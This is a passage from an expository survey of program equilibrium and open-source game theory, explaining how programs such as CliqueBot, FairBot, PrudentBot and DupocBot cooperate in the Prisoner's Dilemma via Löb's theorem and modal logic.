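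In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents defect because cooperating always gives them one unit less utility than defecting, however likely the other player is to cooperate. Dividing the utilities by 3 to bring them between 0 and 1 makes this difference −1/3. With cooperation as action 1, *E* therefore returns 1 with probability (−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3, so the oracle always answers 0. The agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, because it holds the copy's choice fixed while it compares its own actions. Cooperation by proof, which MIRI's researchers had developed earlier, uses the other player's code differently.

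Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, change this part of the setup. Their agents are embedded, which means each treats itself as part of the world it predicts and uses one model to forecast both its own actions and everything else. To make this possible, the paper introduces a reflective universal inductor, an alternative to the oracle that can make predictions about worlds containing agents that use the same inductor. The agents follow evidential decision theory, so they treat an action as evidence about the world as well as a cause of changes in it. Such an agent cooperates with its exact copy because it expects the copy to do whatever it does.

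The result is less clear when the other player is only similar. Suppose the agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *r*, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 2*r* and defecting is worth *r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 3 − 2*r*, so the agent cooperates only if *r* is above 3/4. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will always infer some connection between its own behaviour and its environment's, because worlds with similar agents take less information to describe. But that connection could be too weak to bring *r* anywhere near 3/4, and two AI systems with different designs and training might have little reason to expect a stronger one.

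## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

An agent that cooperates only with players similar to itself has to estimate how similar they are, and reading their source code can remove some of the guesswork. Suppose two people each write a program to play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program reads the other's source code and then cooperates or defects, and the two people receive the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own program.

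The usual argument for defecting assumes that the other player's probability of cooperating is fixed. Here each program can respond to the other's code, so a player can change that probability by submitting a different program. The simplest programs ignore the opponent's code. MIRI's researchers named two of these CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, since no program can get a payoff above 1 against DefectBot. It is harder to find an equilibrium in which both programs cooperate.

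The people who choose which program to submit maximise utility, but the programs need not. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) says that the earliest programs followed a fixed rule and did not calculate expected utilities.

### From superrationality to exact copies

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two rational players should cooperate even in a single round, if each knows that the other is rational. J. V. Howard later compared such players to two good students working on the same sum, who must get the same answer. If both players must choose alike, they do better by cooperating, as two exact copies do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and thought the players only needed to know that they had similar mental abilities.

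Ken Binmore, who thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational, wrote in 1987 that a player must be able to consider opponents who reason differently. He added that if the players are machines, they could exchange their code before the game so that each could check how the other reasons.

Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot. The program has to know its own code, which is possible because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that programs can refer to their own text.

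Two CliqueBots get 2 each. If one person switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot detects the difference and defects, so the person who switched gets at most 1. A pair of CliqueBots is therefore a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz (2004) rediscovered the program in *Program Equilibrium* and connected it to von Neumann's work on computers, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

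Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result about which payoffs can occur in equilibrium. Each player has a threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, since a player can always defect. Any strategies, including random ones, that give every player at least their threat point can be played in equilibrium. The players all submit the same program, which plays these strategies if everyone's code matches and holds anyone who deviates to their threat point.

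In one example from Filan's interview, the first player cooperates with probability 0.6 and the second always cooperates. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and the second gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The second player would prefer a more equal split, but would get at most 1 by submitting any other program. If the first player cooperated with probability below 0.5, the second would get less than 1 and would do better to defect. So letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but also allows many unequal outcomes.

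Tennenholtz considered only programs without loops, which always finish. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) proved a more general folk theorem for ordinary programs, in a model where payoffs shrink as the programs use more computing time.

CliqueBot's cooperation is easy to break. Both programs defect if one contains an extra space, or if one is written as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other as "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the two original CliqueBots would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC and McAfee's was a formula in recursion theory.

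A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with, but two programs would still cooperate only if their programmers had anticipated each other's code. Programmers who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but this is much harder when they write complicated programs independently, perhaps years apart.

### From simulation to proof

A program could instead run the opponent's code and copy what it does. This works if only one of the programs does it, but two such programs would get stuck in the same endless loop as the two programs in Matching Pennies. Oesterheld (2018) later fixed this in *Robust program equilibrium* by giving the program a small random chance of cooperating without running the opponent's code.

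One can often prove something about a program's output without running it. For example, a program that doubles a whole number always returns an even number. FairBot uses this kind of proof to choose its move, cooperating if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot.

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can assign a number to every program and every proof, so they can translate a statement such as "this program cooperates with that one" into a statement about numbers. No algorithm can determine for every statement whether PA proves it, so FairBot as defined here is an idealisation. A practical version would check proofs only up to a fixed length, and two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

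The idea came from Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it. In *AI cooperation in practice* (Slepnev, 2010), he considered two programs that each look for a proof that both will return the same value, and cooperate if they find one. He asked whether they would cooperate even if humans had built one and aliens the other. He offered a tentative proof that they would, after studying the relevant logic for only four days, and later developed it into part of a draft paper, *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (Slepnev, 2012). Barasz and colleagues credit another of his unpublished drafts with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself, which they reproduce with his permission. They built a general theory around that result, which came out of MIRI's April 2013 workshop.

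### Löb's theorem

Slepnev's post began with an easier puzzle about a single program. The program searches for a proof that it will itself return 1, then returns 1 if it finds a proof and 0 otherwise. It returns 1, even though either result seems consistent with the code. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

□P means "PA proves P". By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true"), then PA proves P.

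The theorem implies that PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P. This is surprising because □P → P only expresses trust in PA's own proofs, so we might expect PA to prove it for every P. For example, let P be the false statement "1 = 2". Then □P → P is equivalent to the statement that PA does not prove 1 = 2, which means that PA is consistent. If PA could prove that, it could also prove 1 = 2. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

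The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Such sentences exist for much the same reason that a program can refer to its own code. Suppose PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves each of the following:

1. L is equivalent to □L → P, by the way L is constructed.
2. □L → □P. If L is provable, then so is □L → P. PA can check a proof of L, so □L is provable too, and together they give P.
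3. □L → P, from step 2 and the assumption that □P → P.
4. L, because step 3 is exactly what L means.
5. □L, because PA can check the proof of L in step 4.
6. P, from steps 3 and 5.

In Slepnev's puzzle, let P be the statement "the program returns 1". The code guarantees that the program returns 1 if P is provable, and PA can prove this guarantee. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, so the program finds the proof and returns 1.

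### Why two FairBots cooperate

Now suppose that two people have written FairBots independently, so that the programs have different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues show that PA proves each of these lines:

1. (□A → B) and (□B → A)
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B)
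4. □(A and B) → (A and B)
5. A and B

The first line follows from the definition of FairBot, since each program cooperates if it is provable that the other does. The second combines the two halves of the first. The third holds because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B. The fourth follows from the second and third, and has the form that Löb's theorem requires. The fifth is the theorem's conclusion. Since PA proves both A and B, each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. Neither program runs the other, so the endless loop does not arise.

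A FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects if there is none. Mutual defection therefore also looks consistent at first, since both programs would defect if there were no proof that either cooperates. PA can check a proof, so a proof that one FairBot cooperates leads to a proof that the other does. But to prove that a FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that some statement has no proof. Since an inconsistent system proves every statement, this would amount to PA proving its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

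For example, FairBot defects against DefectBot. Anyone who trusts PA can see this, because PA will never prove that DefectBot cooperates. But PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because it cannot prove its own consistency, and if it were inconsistent it would prove that DefectBot cooperates.

Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the proof, so the logic does not favour cooperation. If two programs each look for a proof that the other defects, and defect if they find one, they will defect against each other for the same reason that FairBots cooperate. So the programmer has to choose which outcome the program tries to prove.

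### What FairBot guarantees

FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. If PA is sound (everything it proves is true), FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and so is unexploitable. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with every opponent, including DefectBot.

Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. A program that defects against FairBot gets 1, because FairBot defects too. A program that cooperates gets at most 2, which is what another FairBot gets. The table lists what the program in each row gets against the program in each column, and treats two CliqueBots as exact copies.

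| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

DefectBot and CliqueBot are also unexploitable, but FairBot cooperates with independently written programs too. Its main weakness, shown in the first column, is that it doesn't exploit CooperateBot. PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues designed a second program, PrudentBot, to avoid this.

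### How robust the cooperation is

Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or number programs and proofs differently, because the argument depends only on what the programs do. They can also use different proof systems, as long as both systems include everything provable in some common core, Löb's theorem applies to the core, and the core can prove that both systems include it. If the core proves that both programs cooperate, then both systems prove it too, so both programs cooperate. The core can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate.

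Two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. They cooperate because both systems include PA. But each FairBot's protection against other opponents depends on its own system, and the second FairBot can be exploited by an opponent that cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. The second FairBot's system proves that this opponent will cooperate, so the FairBot cooperates while the opponent defects.

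FairBot also cooperates with programs that use other methods. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that four designs, including FairBot and his own simulation-based program, all cooperate with one another. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Cooperation among the four is better evidence of robustness than cooperation between two FairBots, since the four designs differ in more than wording. But researchers have no agreed definition of robustness. Oesterheld says in Filan's interview that a game theorist who saw one of his papers at a conference found the lack of a definition strange. These methods also do not reproduce Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

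Computers can now check some of these arguments. The survey for mathematicians *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a version of the theory in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, along with an automated system that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

LaVictoire and colleagues described their setting as artificial, chiefly because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and did not conclude that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in real Prisoner's Dilemmas. They warned that even the versions with limited proof searches might take impossibly long to run. Parties may also have reasons to keep their code secret, as firms with automated trading programs usually do.

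Oesterheld questions which practical programs anyone could prove such things about. He and Filan treat the proofs as standing in for well-founded beliefs about another agent. On that reading, the result matters for real AI systems only if something like Löb's theorem also holds for beliefs that fall short of proof, and Filan says he does not know whether it does.

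## Modal agents and the limits on finding a best one

FairBot's main weakness is that it fails to exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues looked for a program that exploits CooperateBot, cannot be exploited itself, and cooperates with itself and with FairBot. An earlier candidate, Masquerade, did almost all of this, but it defected against the original FairBot. LaVictoire wrote that the group found nothing better until two members, Barasz and Herreshoff, wrote software to work out how such programs play against each other. The group then found PrudentBot.

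### PrudentBot's two conditions

PrudentBot cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom stating that PA is consistent. PA+2 is PA+1 with an axiom stating that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

Like FairBot, PrudentBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It also requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, which never cooperates, so it defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates with every program.

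PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its DefectBot test than for its search for cooperation. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can, because it has PA's consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, FairBot and other PrudentBots would fail the DefectBot test. If it used PA+1 for both, its own defection against DefectBot would depend on the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, so two PrudentBots would fail each other's tests.

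This makes PrudentBot's cooperation more fragile than FairBot's. LaVictoire explained that two PrudentBots cooperate only if the system each uses for the DefectBot test can prove the consistency of the system the other uses to look for cooperation. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 will not cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, although two FairBots with different systems often can cooperate. He suggested using a much stronger system for the DefectBot test. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+100 cooperates with one that uses PA and PA+1, and with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

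### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent is a program whose action depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's behaviour towards it and towards simpler modal agents. The name comes from modal logic, which adds operators such as "necessarily" to ordinary logic. Here the operator is □, for "PA proves". If X(Z) means "X cooperates with Z", the two programs have these formulas:

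- FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot) and □(PA is consistent → not Z(DefectBot))

The last part expresses a proof in PA+1, because proving something in PA+1 is the same as proving in PA that it follows from PA's consistency.

An agent has rank 0 if its formula mentions no agents except itself and its opponent. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions DefectBot. An agent can only refer to other agents of lower rank, so every chain of references ends.

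When two modal agents meet, each one's action depends on what PA can prove about the other's, so their definitions are circular. A circular definition can have no consistent solution, like "this sentence is false", or more than one, like "this sentence is true". The modal fixed-point theorem rules out both problems if every circular reference is inside a □. A solution that does not refer to itself then exists, and PA can prove that any two solutions are equivalent, so any match between two modal agents has one definite outcome. For example, p ↔ □p describes FairBot playing against itself, and its solution is that p is true. The solution of p ↔ ¬□p, a sentence that is true exactly when PA cannot prove it, is "PA is consistent". A computer can find these solutions, as *A primer on provability logic* explains.

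Modal agents respond only to their opponents' behaviour. If Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that two programs act alike against every opponent, every modal agent treats them alike, even if their code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a version that behaves the same but has different code.

### Two matches, world by world

Logicians can evaluate these formulas with a Kripke model, a collection of imaginary worlds in which each statement is true or false. For modal agents, the worlds can be numbered from 0, and □P is true in a world if P is true in every lower-numbered world.

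World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement of the form □P is true there, including "PA proves 1 = 2". PA therefore counts as inconsistent in world 0 and consistent in every later world. PA+1 counts as consistent only from world 2 on, and each later system takes one more world. As the world number rises, each program's move eventually stops changing. The move it settles on is the one it actually makes, assuming that PA, PA+1 and all the later systems are in fact consistent.

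The agents' moves in each world depend only on lower worlds, so we can work upwards from world 0. We first need FairBot's moves against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates in world 0, because everything is provable there. It defects in world 1 and every later world, because DefectBot defected in world 0.

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, FairBot always passes the DefectBot test, because the test is run under the assumption that PA is consistent, which excludes world 0, and FairBot defects against DefectBot in every other world. Each program therefore cooperates in a given world if the other cooperated in all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds to check, so both cooperate there. They then cooperate in world 1 and, by the same reasoning, in every later world.

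CooperateBot always meets PrudentBot's requirement that it cooperate, so PrudentBot's choice depends only on the DefectBot test. CooperateBot passes that test in world 0, which has no lower worlds, and in world 1, where the only lower world is the one the test ignores. From world 2 on, the test covers world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails and PrudentBot defects.

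| World | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against FairBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

If the DefectBot test used PA, it would include world 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot from world 1 on.

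The next table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column. CliqueBot again plays against an exact copy of itself.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

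If each program plays once against each of the five, PrudentBot gets 9, FairBot and CliqueBot get 8, DefectBot gets 7 and CooperateBot gets 4. PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot only because it exploits CooperateBot.

The forum post *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot and PrudentBot also form a strong Nash equilibrium when matched against each other. This is more stable than a Nash equilibrium, because even players who change their programs together cannot all benefit. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because both players would gain by switching together from defection to cooperation.

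### Why PrudentBot has to ask about DefectBot

PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats another program, clumsy as that seems. Barasz and colleagues proved that rank-0 agents, which make no such check, cannot both win FairBot's cooperation and defect against CooperateBot.

Suppose FairBot cooperates with a rank-0 agent X. FairBot does this only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so such a proof exists. PA can verify that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA likewise proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X's formula depends only on what is provable about its opponent's behaviour towards X, so X makes the same move against both. Since X cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

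A rank-0 agent cannot distinguish an opponent that cooperates because the agent does from one that would cooperate anyway. PrudentBot makes this distinction by checking what the opponent does against a defector.

The theorem does not exclude every clever rank-0 agent. One example is a program that defects if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates if PA+1 proves this. It defects against CooperateBot. Against a copy of itself, it defects in world 0 and cooperates in every later world, so the two copies cooperate. The program is unexploitable, but it cannot get FairBot to cooperate.

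The search for a more natural test continues. In the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a more recent forum post, one reader called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked". The post's author proposed a program that checks what its opponent would do given a proof that the program cooperates, and then given a proof that the program defects. The author later found a flaw that seemed fatal, because showing that the program cooperates with FairBot requires assuming consistency inside the imagined case as well as in reality. PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1.

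### Three obstacles to a best agent

No program does best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. X then gets at most 1, while DefectBot gets 3. Barasz and colleagues considered whether PrudentBot might still be optimal in some useful sense among modal agents, and found three obstacles.

Some agents punish sensible play. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. An unexploitable program never cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it and it gets at most 1, while CooperateBot gets 2. Almost any behavior can be punished this way, because whenever two modal agents play differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

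PrudentBot does not dominate FairBot, contrary to the LessWrong wiki entry *Modal combat*. PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all five programs in the table, but it does worse against an agent that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot meets this condition, and the two cooperate and get 2 each, while PrudentBot does not meet it and gets 1.

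JustBot exposes a different problem. It cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same criterion, so the two always act alike. Since JustBot doesn't check how its opponent treats JustBot, the most profitable strategy is to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot, which gives 2 from the first and 3 from the second. A program that compares source code can do this, but a modal agent cannot, because it has to treat programs with the same behaviour alike. Ignoring the wording of code makes modal agents' cooperation robust, but here it means they earn one point less.

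Each modal agent searches for proofs only up to some level in the tower of systems PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, and WaitFairBot exploits this limit. Version K of WaitFairBot defects in worlds 0 to K. In each later world n, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated in every world from K to n−1.

Suppose K is 2 and the opponent is PrudentBot. In worlds 0 to 2 WaitFairBot plays exactly like DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates in world 0 and then defects. In world 3 WaitFairBot checks PrudentBot's move in world 2, which was to defect, and defects too. The same check fails in every later world, so both programs get 1. CooperateBot would have got 2 against WaitFairBot. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has the same problem, because its move settles on defection at some world and some version of WaitFairBot waits past that world.

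A programmer might respond by writing a program that cooperates with opponents too complicated to analyse. In the comments on LaVictoire's announcement, one participant objected that this would reward programs that are unreadable and defect. Another worried that refusing to cooperate with such opponents would in practice mean defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter. The answer was that a clever program can still make its response to a particular opponent easy to prove, even if the rest of its strategy is complicated. This seems right, but it means that the more capable program has to be written with that proof in mind.

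These obstacles do not rule out a useful definition of optimality. Barasz and colleagues left the question open and suggested looking beyond modal agents, such as to programs that cooperate with any opponent they can prove is both cooperative and unexploitable. A later comment on *Modal combat* concluded that the evidence is against any deeply useful form of optimality in this setting. The 2014 paper informally described PrudentBot as good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, because nobody should expect a TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally.

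### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

The case for preferring PrudentBot to FairBot depends on whether it is right to defect against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. FairBot cooperates with it, and that could be considered a virtue.

Barasz and colleagues answer with an example they call facetious. You have a cold and have to decide whether to go out, which would infect your friends. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, with a small chance of starting a full outbreak there. You know it almost certainly won't. On these payoffs, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, and it is playing CooperateBot. Few people would feel obliged to go out and infect their friends in return. LaVictoire similarly argued that nobody owes a rock a concession for not falling on them.

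The example is weak as a Prisoner's Dilemma because the virus's payoffs are wrong. According to a footnote in the paper, making the host sicker usually gives a cold virus fewer chances to spread, so the virus gives up nothing by staying mild. But the argument depends only on the host's payoffs. If the virus will do the same thing whatever the host decides, the host faces an ordinary single-agent decision, and staying at home is better.

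A trusting person is a harder case. LaVictoire replied that if you care about the other party enough to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting them, the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is correct, but it makes the defence true almost by definition. A payoff of 3 is already defined as better than 2, and CooperateBot's move is fixed, so any concern about fairness has to be included in the payoffs before the game starts.

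The defence is weaker when other programs respond to how CooperateBot is treated. People often judge others by how they treat those who cannot retaliate, and the agent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot is a simple model of this. PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against a CooperateBot and one point less against an agent of this kind. If the two programs' results differ only against these opponents, PrudentBot does better only if CooperateBots are the more common of the two.

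A commenter on LaVictoire's post raised a similar difficulty with a family of programs that starts with CooperateBot. Each later member simulates its opponent against the previous member and copies the opponent's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the next member defects against PrudentBot, and so does every member after that. A program that accepted a worse result against one member could get mutual cooperation from many others. LaVictoire replied that he thought of CooperateBots as occurring naturally, and that he was content to defect against the whole family unless he expected the later members to be more common than CooperateBots. So even the case for PrudentBot depends on a guess about which opponents are common.

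### Whether rational agents will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues answered "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate. People can read each other only slightly compared with programs that exchange source code. The researchers considered governments and corporations closer to the paper's agents than individuals are, but did not think the results would carry over easily to those either. They claimed only to have shown that a more advanced approach to decisions was possible, not that it was practical.

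Modal agents search through proofs of unlimited length, so no physical computer could run them, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. LaVictoire said that even with a limit on length, he would not enter a proof-searching program in a LessWrong tournament then under way, because it would run out of time before finding the proofs it needed. *Math for AI safety* is more optimistic about the setting and considers program games a natural model for AI agents that are beginning to do business with each other, though whether the model fits depends on how much such agents can prove about each other.

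The Prisoner's Dilemma is also an unusually easy game to cooperate in, because mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement. In many other games, several agreements would benefit both players, but each player prefers a different one. Programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn such games into bargaining problems without solving them. For example, two programs' owners might prefer different deals, and each program might carry out its part of its owner's preferred deal only if it can prove that the other program will accept that deal. Neither finds a proof, so both do what they would have done without an agreement. Barasz and colleagues expected probabilistic reasoning to add complications, since it would also let players agree on random mixtures of actions.

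They listed games with three or more players as another open problem. Their example was three agents who can read each other's code and have to divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority agrees on a split. Suppose the prize is 10, and A and B agree to take 5 each. C can offer B 6 and keep 4, which both prefer. A can then offer C 5 and keep the other 5, which again leaves both better off. Every split is open to such an offer, because at least one agent has a positive share and the other two could do better by dividing the whole prize between themselves. Reading each other's code does not settle which split the agents should agree on.

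## Versions with limited computation, simulation or partial information

FairBot and PrudentBot defect when the proof they search for does not exist, but a program usually cannot establish by searching that no proof exists. If FairBot plays DefectBot and checks possible proofs one at a time, it never finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates and never runs out of proofs to check, so it never makes a move. A real program needs a limit on its search and a default action to take when it reaches that limit.

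### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, studied a FairBot with a limited proof search in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. This FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. If *k* is very small, it defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof is that short. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies do when *k* is enormous. At first, none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

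The two copies cooperate, but proving this requires keeping track of the lengths of other proofs. Let P(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every *k*, P(*k*) is true if P(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Critch proved that if *f*(*k*) grows fast enough, the system also proves P(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

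Writing down *k* takes about log₂ *k* binary digits, so a proof that mentions *k* is at least that long. A proof that another proof exists is also longer than the original. Critch expected it to be longer by only a constant factor in systems designed for easy checking, in which case *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than log *k*. For two FairBots, *f*(*k*) is *k*, which grows much faster than log *k*. When *k* is a trillion, log₂ *k* is only about 40.

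The argument uses a sentence L(*k*) that means "if L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, then P(*k*)". Here *g*(*k*) grows faster than log *k* but more slowly than *f*(*k*).

1. If L(*k*) has a proof of at most *g*(*k*) characters, a somewhat longer proof shows that it does.
2. Together, these two proofs yield a proof of P(*k*), which is shorter than *f*(*k*) when *k* is large.
3. By assumption, a proof that short guarantees P(*k*). This establishes L(*k*) for every large *k*.
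4. The argument so far has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular *k* adds only a small multiple of log *k* characters. For large *k* the total is below *g*(*k*), so L(*k*) has a short enough proof, and P(*k*) follows.

Critch also found a criterion for cooperation between programs with different code and different limits. An agent with limit *k* is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most *k* + G(*n*) characters that its opponent cooperates with it, where *n* is the length of the opponent's code. G(*n*) lets the agent use longer proofs about longer programs. Any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other if G grows fast enough and both limits are above a common threshold. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates, but PrudentBot isn't G-fair, since it also tests how its opponent treats DefectBot.

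This cooperation is a problem for causal decision theory. Suppose two of these FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment. Neither printout affects the other, so defecting seems to gain a point. Critch replied that this gain is not available, because no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it. The agents with reflective oracles defected because they treated the other player's choice as fixed, an assumption that fails here.

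### DupocBot and CupodBot

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) renamed the FairBot with a proof-length limit DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and introduced an opposite version, CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CupodBot defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

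If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, and CupodBot never exploits an opponent. When *k* is large, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect, which may seem surprising because CupodBot looks like the nicer program.

Critch and his co-authors presented the DupocBot case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect. Some people try to work up from smaller limits, as they might in a repeated game, but the program needs a proof about limit *k* itself. Most often, they expect an endless regress in which each program has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something. Since no finite proof could contain this regress, they conclude that both programs defect. The sentence L(*k*) avoids the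 regress by referring to itself, so the proof does not have to spell out each level.

Programs that act randomly can still cooperate with each other. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two such programs play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 if *q* is 0.9.

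Critch and colleagues suggest that the results could apply to human institutions. Two organisations might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well, while each is ready to pull out once it is sure the other will. If they opened their records to each other, they could cause the breakdown that both feared. The researchers recommend that such organisations adopt policies more like DupocBot's before becoming transparent. This is an analogy, since no organisation decides by searching for formal proofs, but self-fulfilling expectations are familiar in economics, for example from currency crises.

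The 2022 paper left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot. It conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and suggested a possible argument from symmetry, but the proof system might not treat the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem for a proof system that does. One of that system's axioms assigns the number 0 to one action and 1 to the other, without specifying which is which. Swapping the two names throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

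The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's, and CupodBot's into DupocBot's, so the two must make opposite moves when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This holds for every limit *k*, but a different proof system might need a separate argument.

The table lists the payoffs for large *k*, with the row program's payoff first.

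| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| CupodBot | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

If two people could submit only these programs, each would do better with DupocBot whatever the other submitted. Both programs would then cooperate and each person would get 2, whereas the dominant choice in the original game leads to mutual defection.

### Computer-checked proofs and failed searches

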